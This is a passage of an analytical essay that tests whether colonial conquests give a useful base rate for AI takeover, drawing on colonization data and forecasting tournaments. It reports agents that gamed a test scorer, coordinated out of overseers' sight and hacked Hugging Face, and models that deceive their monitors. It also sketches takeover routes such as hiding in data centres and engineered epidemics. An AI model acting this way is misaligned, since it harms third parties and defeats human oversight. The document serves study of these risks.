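| Ethiopia and Italy | 1896 | No | No | No |
| **Share with a bad outcome** | | **6 of 16 (38%)** | **5 of 16 (31%)** | **0 or 1 of 16 (0–6%)** |

This is an illustrative sample, not an estimate of the true rate. It includes many of these cases because they are exceptions to the famous ones, which biases the figures downwards. It can show how much the answer depends on definitions, even with a fixed list of cases.

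Tasmania is the only case where a people may have disappeared, and whether they did depends on what counts as a people. Thousands of people today are descended from Aboriginal Tasmanians, many through women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands, and they consider themselves the same people. For more than a century, though, writers said that the Tasmanians had died out in 1876, when a woman called Truganini died.

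The figure for self-rule depends heavily on the time limit, and also on whether brief losses count. Italy's occupation of Ethiopia and the American-led occupation of Japan after 1945 both fell within a century of the encounters in the table, so counting brief losses would raise the share to 7 of 16, or 44%. If we drop the time limit and count every case in which a European power, or a state that European settlers founded, eventually took lasting control, the share is 11 of 16, or 69%. Britain eventually took Calicut and Aden, and the peoples who had outlasted the Norse, Narváez and Soto lost their independence to later arrivals.

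Calicut is also hard to classify if we count whole wars instead of single battles. The attack of 1510 failed, but in 1513 Calicut made peace and let the Portuguese build a fort. Historians therefore often treat the war of 1500 to 1513 as a Portuguese victory. In 1526 Calicut besieged the fort, and the Portuguese abandoned it. Goa would have been even harder to classify, since it would have gone into the table as a conquest, a defeat and another conquest in the same year.

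The choice of cases matters just as much. Discussions of AI rarely mention five other conquests, those of the Guanches of the Canary Islands, the Taíno of Hispaniola, the Muisca of Colombia, the Quiché Maya of Guatemala and the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, whom Māori with muskets invaded in 1835. Adding them would raise the share of societies that had lost self-rule after a century from 5 of 16 to 10 of 21, or 48%. A forecaster who has decided to use encounters between unequal societies therefore still faces the reference class problem.

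### Memory, shared lessons and disease

People remember dramatic encounters better than dull ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 encounters end in conquest, and that later writers mention 90% of the conquests but only 10% of the rest. We then hear of 18 conquests and 8 other encounters, and conclude that 69% end in conquest when the true share is 20%. (These figures are invented.)

Accounts of people famous for their successes can also leave out their failures. The entry on Albuquerque at New Advent, a Catholic reference site, says that he "destroyed" Calicut in 1510 and "occupied a strong position at Aden" in 1513. A forecaster who compiled a list from that entry would record two failures as successes. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's talk, one participant recalled reading that 19 of 21 attempts to conquer India had succeeded, "Or something like that". That figure may be right for the invasions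 somebody thought worth recording, but those probably don't include armies that turned back at a mountain pass.

Forgetting can also make the record look too mild. Every list will omit any small people that a stronger neighbour destroyed before anyone wrote about either of them, and any people that died of a newcomer's disease before the newcomer reached them. We can't tell from the surviving accounts whether these losses outnumber the forgotten failures.

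Even without this bias, the three conquests Kokotajlo cites would count as fewer than three pieces of evidence. The conquerors came from neighbouring kingdoms within about thirty years of each other, with similar weapons, and Pizarro learned from Cortés. Kokotajlo rules out luck because of this shared background, but it also makes the second and third victories weaker evidence about how conquerors from elsewhere would fare.

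Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. If the outcomes of each pair of n cases have correlation ρ, the cases carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three conquests with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore count as 1.5 independent cases. Laplace's rule assumes a 50% chance of success before any trials. After three successes in three independent trials, it gives the next attempt an 80% chance. With 1.5 trials the chance is 71%, and if the three conquests are really one case it is 67%, not much above the initial 50%. All of these figures are too high, because the rule requires a fair sample of attempts and this sample favors successes.

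The failures in the table aren't independent either. Albuquerque led the attacks on both Calicut and Aden, and many of the Portuguese who sailed to China had served in the same wars.

Disease makes it hard to isolate the effect of a technology gap in these cases. Nine of the sixteen peoples had little or no prior exposure to the diseases of Europe and Asia, and four of those nine had lost self-rule after a century. Of the seven with prior exposure, only Malacca had lost self-rule. This difference can't be attributed to disease alone, because peoples who had been cut off from Europe and Asia had missed the inventions as well as the diseases, so they usually faced a wide technology gap too.

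To separate the effects of weapons and disease, we need societies that faced a wide gap in weapons but no new diseases. The closest example is the European conquest of Africa between about 1880 and 1914. With machine guns and quinine, Europeans conquered nearly the whole continent, while Ethiopia and Liberia stayed independent. This suggests that a wide gap in weapons can be enough for conquest without an epidemic. The separation isn't perfect, though, because a cattle plague in the 1890s brought famine to much of eastern and southern Africa.

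### Data on 111 countries

Economists have collected data on which countries Europeans colonized, rather than choosing encounters. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) covers every non-European country with more than half a million people for which the necessary information was available. These 111 countries had 95.4% of the population outside Europe. Western European powers colonized 92 of them, or 83%, at some time between 1463 and 1937.

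Nine of the other 19 also came under foreign rule, seven under Russia and two, South Korea and Taiwan, under Japan. Ertan and colleagues didn't count them because they were studying only Western European colonization overseas. Including them raises the share to 101 of 111, or 91%. Ethiopia is among the 92 because of its five years under Italy. China is among the 19, although Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay, writing about the effects of colonial rule on India, describe it as a country where colonization was "later and lighter".

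The more useful part of the study is about which countries escaped colonization. Ertan and colleagues measured each country's early development in three ways: how long ago its people began farming, how much experience of organized states they had before 1500, and how many important technologies, such as writing, steel and firearms, they used in 1500. They then estimated how each measure was related to a country's chance of being colonized, after allowing for distance from Europe, latitude and malaria.

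Countries that scored higher on any of the three measures were less likely to be colonized, and those that were colonized usually became colonies later. The relationship was strongest for how long ago people had taken up farming. By the study's measure of fit, all the factors together explained over half of the variation in which countries Europeans colonized, and early development alone explained about a quarter. Countries further from Europe by sea were also less likely to be colonized. Malaria delayed colonization but didn't significantly change whether it happened.

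The published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), keeps the main finding. The relationship between early development and colonization held up with other measures of development and disease. The effects of distance, latitude and disease depended more on which countries the sample included.

Their results fit the idea that the size of the technological gap matters. Someone who wants a base rate from colonial history should therefore expect a much worse outcome for a society with stone tools than for one with cannon.

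The results don't fully remove the problem of disease. The malaria measure captures a danger to Europeans, not the epidemics they brought with them, and societies with a long history of farming had usually lived with more infectious diseases. The 2012 paper provides a partial check by repeating the analysis for the 81 countries in Asia and Africa, where European diseases were mostly not new. Early development was again associated with a lower chance of colonization. But among the 62 of those countries that Europeans colonized, early development explained less than 7% of the variation in when they were colonized.

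The outcome also depended on what the newcomers wanted. *Land productivity and colonization*, which covers 136 present-day countries from 1462 to 1922, finds that the quality of a country's land helps explain its colonial history. India's treatment of the Sentinelese is an extreme example, since a people with nothing outsiders want may survive next to a power that could easily defeat them.

If we use present-day countries as cases, we can't find out how often peoples disappear, because a people that vanished completely doesn't have a country. The Aztecs and their Tlaxcalan enemies both count as Mexico, the Mapuche as Chile, and the Tasmanians as Australia.

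The share of countries that were colonized doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeded. A country counts as colonized if any attempt in almost five centuries succeeded, however many had failed before. Suppose that each attempt has a 16% chance of success and that every country faces ten independent attempts. The chance of resisting all ten is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%, so 83% of countries would eventually fall, as in the 2012 data, even though most attempts would fail. These data provide only the rate per country, which is what a forecaster would need if they expect many attempts at AI takeover over several decades. A forecaster who imagines one AI making one attempt would need the rate per attempt.

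## How advanced AI differs from a foreign society

A forecaster who takes a rate from colonial history, whether per country or per attempt, still has to adjust it for the ways AI differs from a Spanish expedition. Kahneman adjusted his guess about a woman's height in the same way after learning that her son played basketball. AI differs from an expedition in many ways, some of which would raise the estimate and others lower it.

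### People build AI systems

The Aztecs had no influence over what sort of men sailed from Cuba in 1519. People, by contrast, choose what an AI system learns from, reward some kinds of behaviour over others, and can withhold or delete a version they dislike. This control should make AI takeover less likely than conquest, and is much of why Barnett expects AI systems to fit into human society.

OpenAI used this power in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model. The company said it wanted the model to be better at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

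But developers can only select for what they can observe, and training can reward the wrong thing. In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Three investigators from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't asked them to attack another company, but they did so because it seemed useful for getting a good score.

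People who work on these systems disagree about how serious this is. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that the most advanced internal models reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought developers could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training. The sources are anonymous, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls such fears a distraction, although Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* also quotes him saying "we have to shut the labs down" if the models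 prove unsafe.

The views of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are closer to those of the worried employees. The title of his September essay, "An Alien Mind", suggests a very different picture from Barnett's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, paraphrases him as saying that nobody is prepared for the consequences of AI that is smarter than people, and that alignment (getting AI systems to have the aims we intend) is the core problem of AI research.

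Building AI ourselves also raises the risk in one respect. Cortés had to get to Tenochtitlan and persuade Moctezuma to let him in, but companies give AI agents access to their code and email from the start, because the agents are of little use without it.

### What each side knows about the other

At first, Cortés could speak to the Aztecs only through two interpreters. Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom a local people had given him, translated from Nahuatl into Maya, and Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spanish castaway, translated the Maya into Spanish. An AI system trained on human writing can use the languages people speak today from the start. Its training also gives it a good knowledge of law and computer security, and includes several accounts of how Cortés conquered the Aztecs. These advantages raise the risk compared with the conquests.

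Kokotajlo concedes that no AI would have experience of taking over a world, but suggests that greater intelligence might be just as useful. We don't know whether it would. The conquistadors learned from real campaigns, including some that went badly, whereas an AI might not get a second attempt if its first failed.

People also know far more about AI than Moctezuma knew about Cortés. Moctezuma's scouts could count the Spaniards' horses but couldn't read Cortés's plans, whereas developers can test one model in thousands of invented situations and read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This lowers the risk, though the advantage seems to be shrinking. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that models "have become increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable".

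### Chips and electricity

AI systems run on chips that wear out, in buildings that need electricity and cooling. Making new chips requires some of the most complicated factories in the world and thousands of skilled people to run them. An AI that killed those people, or drove them from their jobs, would eventually stop working. This dependence lowers the risk, especially of a sudden and violent takeover.

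The Spaniards depended on their hosts in Tenochtitlan too, but they found new hosts in Tlaxcala after the Aztecs drove them out. An AI that lost access to one company's data centre might likewise find another company, or another country, willing to run it. It might not even need willing hosts. If it hid among the other programs in its developer's own data centre, people would go on supplying it with electricity without knowing it was there.

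Sceptics question how an AI could stop depending on human workers. It would need robots that could run mines, power stations and chip factories, and nobody has nearly enough of them. People disagree mostly about how long that will remain true, and whether an AI could take control before then and keep using human workers, as the Spaniards did.

People are becoming dependent on AI, which makes switching it off more disruptive. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time in September, and Altman and Brockman say this came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a company can still stop its own systems when it decides to, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a company could stop a system that was trying to avoid being stopped.

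### Copies and coordination

Cortés waited months for reinforcements, and the largest group to arrive had orders to arrest him. By contrast, anyone with enough chips can start a thousand copies of a trained model in minutes. Each copy has all the original's skills, and the copies can exchange messages almost instantly.

The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence about whether AI systems would use this ability to work together. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate and set up a message board. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own task so that the others could learn something useful. Kokotajlo predicted in 2020 that AI systems would be good at coordinating, and the July attack is much better evidence for this than the conquistadors were.

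It still falls well short of showing that AI systems could govern a country together. The agents cooperated over a few days to cheat on a test, and about 500 of them didn't join the attack. They also all came from one company, so we can't tell whether agents from rival companies would have trusted each other.

Copying can also help the people trying to keep control. If investigators find a flaw in one copy, they have found it in all of them, and a developer can assign a thousand copies to watch the others for signs of trouble. This monitoring works only if the watchers are on the developer's side, because otherwise the developer has a thousand more agents to control.

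### A gap that changes within months

Spanish weapons hardly changed during the conquest of Mexico, so anyone who survived the first battles could learn to fight against them. The Mapuche had decades to become good riders, and Ethiopia had time to buy modern rifles before the Italians invaded. People facing AI may have less time, because the next version could arrive before they have learned to handle the current one.

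Pachocki has published a chart of how OpenAI's models have improved, using a measure called perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that always gave the correct piece of text a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say the chart shows "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports his warning that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, and that researchers' ability to monitor it might not keep up.

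A fast-growing gap raises the risk, but people have some control over how fast it grows. The Aztecs couldn't ask Spain to stop building ships. AI companies have slowed down several times since the July attack:

- In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported.
- In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got limited access to the internet. According to Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, it resumed on October 1 with new safeguards.
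- It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes a wider push within the industry at the time to slow down until safety measures caught up.
- By December, its rival Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

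These pauses are good evidence that the weaker side can respond, at least when the trouble is obvious. But they lasted only weeks, and competition pushed the companies to start again. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after shelving its predecessor and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Singh also reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which suggests that the agents did a lot before anyone stopped them. METR and Redwood announced that they had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems three weeks after training resumed.

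OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new requirements slow down its releases. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so Pachocki wants all developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they can monitor AI better. He hasn't said what the first limit should be. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but prefer other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could cheat. They point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would have very poor perplexity on ordinary English, so it would stay within the limit however capable it was.

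### Motives

The conquistadors wanted labour, tribute and converts, all of which require living people. Spanish settlers held grants of Indigenous labour, so epidemics that killed their workers cost them money. British settlers in Tasmania mainly wanted land for sheep and had little reason to keep its inhabitants alive. An AI that could do most work better than people would have even less use for them as workers. Losing control to AI could therefore be worse than being conquered by Spain, but this doesn't make losing control more likely.

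An AI might not attempt a takeover at all. Cortés's men joined him hoping to get rich, which they would have wanted whatever anyone had taught them, whereas an AI system's aims come from its training and might be harmless. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't seem to have wanted power over anyone, but they caused serious trouble while pursuing a narrow aim. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's aims to lead it to take the resources people need, while Barnett sees little evidence for that.

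Some Spaniards took the side of the conquered. Bartolomé de las Casas, a priest who had held Indigenous labourers, gave them up in 1514 and spent the next fifty years campaigning against the settlers' cruelty. He helped persuade the king to issue the New Laws of 1542, which banned the enslavement of Indigenous people and stopped settlers from leaving their labour grants to their heirs. Settlers in Peru rebelled, and the king withdrew the ban on inheritance in 1545. Las Casas did some good, but much too late for most of the people he was trying to protect.

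Some AI systems might also take our side. Developers try to train all of them to care about people, which the Spanish crown never managed to do with its captains. But Las Casas and Pizarro were different men with different experiences, whereas copies of one model have had the same training, so most copies would probably make the same choice about whether to defend us. If one wouldn't, we shouldn't count on another to dissent as Las Casas did.

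### Would AI trade with us?

An AI with different aims might still prefer a bargain to a fight. A common reply is that people don't trade with ants, which usually means that the strong have no reason to bargain with the weak because they can take whatever they want. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this reply is wrong about ants. Ants could do plenty of things we would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing pests away from crops, and we can't force them to do any of it.

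Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants to clean. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, and that much sugar would cost about $3, so she guesses that $5 would hire them. A colony of that size might carry away 70 grams of crumbs in a day, more than she thinks people drop on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner in the United States costs around $35 an hour. According to Grace, we don't hire the ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay them. They may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. AI systems can talk to us and understand a promise, so the main obstacle to trade with ants wouldn't apply to them.

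Grace is right that the ant comparison is a bad argument, and that communication matters more than people assume. As she points out, "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful to tell an ant, and it doesn't require difficult concepts. This makes an objection from one of her readers seem too pessimistic. The reader argued that ants fail to communicate because they can't think at the required level, and that a far more advanced AI might find us just as limited.

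The conquests are a more serious problem for anyone reassured by Grace's argument. The Spaniards could communicate with the Aztecs and still preferred conquest to trade. Cortés made a deal with the Tlaxcalans because he needed them. Grace acknowledges that AI may eventually be able to do everything we can, whereas ants will always have abilities we lack.

Economists generally hold that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as that party's time is limited. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him. But an AI can be copied, which makes its time cheap. If running another copy to do an hour of a person's work cost 10 cents, no employer would have a reason to pay the person more than that, which is too little to live on.

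Even a useful trading partner may be worth attacking. Suppose an AI values peaceful trade at 10, full control at 100 and a failed takeover at −50, because people would shut it down. (The numbers are made up.) If p is its chance of success, it gains by attacking when

100p − 50(1 − p) > 10

which means when p is above 40%. If failure cost it nothing, it would gain by attacking at anything above 10%. The prospect of trade therefore protects us best when a takeover would be hard and people could punish a failed attempt.

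### No accidental epidemics

The Spanish did not plan the smallpox epidemic that weakened the Aztecs in 1520. AI systems carry no germs, so they wouldn't get this kind of help by accident. This is the clearest reason to expect an AI takeover to be harder than the conquests in the Americas, though the Portuguese victories in the Indian Ocean didn't depend on an epidemic.

An AI might cause an epidemic on purpose, by designing a pathogen and persuading or paying someone to make it. No disease could harm the AI itself, which would be a greater advantage than the Spaniards' immunity to smallpox. But the AI would need a laboratory and people willing to work there, and the epidemic might kill the workers who keep its chips running.

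Harmful software may be a closer counterpart to smallpox, since it can spread by itself to the computers of people who have never met whoever released it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a "swarm" of computers under AI control could take over the internet in less than a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Such an attack could do enormous damage, but people can repair computers, so the damage to them would be less permanent than the smallpox deaths of 1520.

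### Human allies

Cortés needed tens of thousands of local warriors, and an AI would probably need people too. It might find them easily, since governments and companies already compete with each other. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their first audiences because they claimed to speak for a powerful state. An AI agent that sends messages in a large company's name could get a hearing in much the same way.

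The Tlaxcalans knew they were fighting beside foreigners, but people who helped an AI might not think of themselves as its allies. A manager who keeps running an AI that behaves suspiciously because a rival company won't pause is helping it, whatever the manager intends. Some employees in Daily Sabah's account fear that their executives will put profits ahead of safety. The companies dispute this, and Anthropic says it may slow down or hold back releases even when that is costly.

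People may be less divided about AI than the peoples of Mexico were about the Aztecs, since an AI takeover would threaten everyone. Some American politicians want to ban superintelligent AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison sentence for developing it. People also have AI systems on their side, whereas Moctezuma had no Spanish troops to send against Cortés. If those systems remain loyal, they could be people's most useful allies.

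### Adjusting the historical rate

| Difference from the conquests | Effect on the risk | Evidence from 2026 | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build and select AI | Lowers it, if tests reveal how a system will behave | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but its agents had already attacked Hugging Face | Whether selection still works on systems that can deceive |
| AI starts with knowledge of us and access to our computers | Raises it | Agents broke into a company's systems | Whether intelligence can replace experience |
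| People can inspect AI | Lowers it, but perhaps less each year | More capable models are harder to monitor | Whether monitoring can catch up |
| AI depends on human-run chips and power | Lowers it for now | Companies paused training when they chose to | How soon robots could replace the workers |
| Copies can coordinate | Raises it if their aims are bad, and may lower it if their aims are good | About 700 of 1,200 agents joined one attack | Whether rival companies' systems would cooperate |
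| The gap changes within months | Raises it, unless people slow development | Progress sped up, and pauses lasted weeks | Whether developers can agree on limits |
| AI may not want what conquerors wanted | Unclear for the chance of an attempt, worse for people if it succeeds | Agents did harm while pursuing a test score | What aims training produces |
| AI can bargain with us | Lowers it while we have something to offer | None directly | Whether we would stay useful |
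| No accidental epidemics | Lowers it compared with the Americas | None directly | Whether an AI could cause one deliberately |
| Human allies | Raises it, though people have AI allies too | Companies compete despite safety worries | Whether people would unite |

One problem with giving each row a number and applying the total to the historical rate is that the rows affect different things. Training mostly affects whether an AI would attempt a takeover, while copying mostly affects whether the attempt would succeed. The conquests are evidence only about whether an attempt would succeed.

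The historical rate also mixes cases that need different corrections. If we leave out the peoples who had no prior exposure to Europe's diseases, we also leave out many of the cases with the widest technology gaps, and the gap between AI and people might be very wide.

The differences also change each other's effects. Suppose, with invented figures again, that an AI that could run its own power stations would have a 10% chance of taking over. Needing human workers to run them would cut this to 2%. Being able to start a pandemic would raise it to 40%, but only for an AI that didn't need the workers, since otherwise the pandemic would shut it down too. An AI with both features would therefore still have a 2% chance. A forecaster who corrected for each feature separately would get the wrong answer, either 32% by subtracting 8 points and adding 30, or 8% by dividing by five and multiplying by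 four.

We can't tell whether copying an AI makes people safer or less safe until we know whether training has made it loyal. Several of the corrections would also soon be out of date. The correction for dependence on human workers shrinks as robots improve, and the correction for monitoring has apparently been shrinking with each more capable model.

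## How well base-rate forecasters have predicted AI

No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can check a historical rate for one, however carefully they adjust it. But we can check forecasts of how fast AI would improve, including some by people known for starting with base rates. Those people predicted AI progress less accurately than the specialists did. If they had done better, we would have some reason to trust base rates about takeover as well, but it takes some care to say what follows from their doing worse.

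### The tournament of 2022

Most of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor found the written reasons from this tournament very speculative. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts, who ranged from AI researchers to graduate students in synthetic biology. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century.

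The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for extinction by nuclear war or disease, but the gap was widest for AI. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the near future.

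The tournament compared superforecasters with experts, so it tested base-rate forecasting only indirectly. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate but adjust it for the details of the case, and the experts could use base rates too.

Some readers thought the superforecasters hadn't heard the arguments for worrying about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, wasn't long enough to absorb them. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who considered AI overhyped, and that he was unprepared to argue with them.

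### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The institute tested this explanation with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people spent April and May 2023 on the question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The eleven "concerned" participants were researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

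The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarize that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
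|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Little of even this small change came from the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, the base rate that Freitas-Groff found hard to estimate.

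Participants in adversarial collaborations like this one often fail to persuade their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported a change in belief, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated. In the 2023 study, each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they still disagreed.

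The Forecasting Research Institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the medians of 20% and 0.12% don't show what experts or superforecasters in general believe. It also defined "existential catastrophe" narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI that ruled over billions of living people wouldn't count. One reader of the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind, and so found the focus on extinction confusing.

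### Which claim is extraordinary?

Much of the argument was about who had the burden of proof. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants thought the extraordinary claim was that people would keep living safely beside something cleverer than themselves, because the arrival of humans had been so bad for mammoths and other large animals.

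Each side used a base rate, and choosing between the two base rates is another case of the reference class problem. The participants also mentioned the Industrial Revolution, the growth that followed other new technologies, and earlier panics such as the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Rosenberg and colleagues don't list colonial conquest among the examples.

The sceptics also applied base rates to arguments, pointing out that long chains of theoretical reasoning about vague concepts like "intelligence" have often led to false conclusions. Some of the concerned participants replied that AI would change the world too much for base rates to help, and that the argument had to be about the systems themselves. One of them said that if different reference classes suggest different priors, nobody should start out extremely confident. That is a fair criticism of a sceptic who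 gives disaster a tiny probability, but it applies equally to anyone who starts out nearly certain of it.

Both sides also said that a long chain of specific events is unlikely, and drew opposite conclusions. The sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are four independent problems, such as giving AI the right aims or noticing in time that it has the wrong ones, and that people have a 30% chance of failing at each. (The figures are invented.)

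- If people die out only when they fail at all four, the risk is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.
- If failing at any one of the four is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

Two people could agree about every step and still reach conclusions this far apart. To make progress, they would have to ask whether people could recover from each failure, and they can't learn that from base rates for long chains of events.

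The sceptics also doubted that an AI would want to kill everyone. One said that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to kill them all. A concerned participant answered that an AI wouldn't need to hate us to kill us if it had another use for the Earth's resources.

### The search for a question that would settle it

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers might change people's minds. Most of the answers were due by 2030. The best one for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant put the chance of this at 25%, and the median sceptic at 1%.

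Rosenberg and colleagues show how little even this question would help with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Combining their views gives a 22% chance that METR would find the abilities, so the gap they should expect is

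0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

This is about one point less than before. The question brings them closer mainly because Yael would be reassured if nothing happened.

The sceptics' starting estimate was so low that they could hardly have expected a near-term question to change it much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance that they will soon put it at 1% or more. If they gave that a 20% chance, their estimate today would have to be at least 20% of 1%, which is 0.2%. So the sceptics could be quite open to evidence and still expect to learn almost nothing about the risk by 2030.

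Participants expected other people's changes of mind to affect their forecasts more than most events would. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. One of the most informative for the concerned participants was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic said this result wouldn't affect their own estimate at all. Presumably both sides expected people they trusted to change their minds only for good reasons.

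All these answers are unstable, so they are a poor guide to what people will actually think in 2030. The concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if there were two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first, was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour.

Events since then have nearly met the conditions of one of the questions, on whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system by 2030 because it had sought power. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%. Qualifying behaviour included hacking by an AI acting on its own. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company has since paused and withheld models, but it is debatable whether the agents were seeking power and whether a pause counts as disabling a system. Even a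 clear case wouldn't have moved the sceptics far, since their median estimate if it happened was 0.20%.

### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

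| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

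The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts' forecasts would be about 65 times better. But anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to be wrong about all four, so the four results count as little more than one. If we treat them as one and use a typical row, the experts did about three times better, which is modest evidence in their favour.

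The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected faster technological progress in general. On climate technology, both groups overestimated progress, the experts by more. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

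On AI, though, even the experts gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance. Forecasters who do badly by starting from base rates therefore can't fix the problem just by deferring to experts.

### A trend is a reference class too

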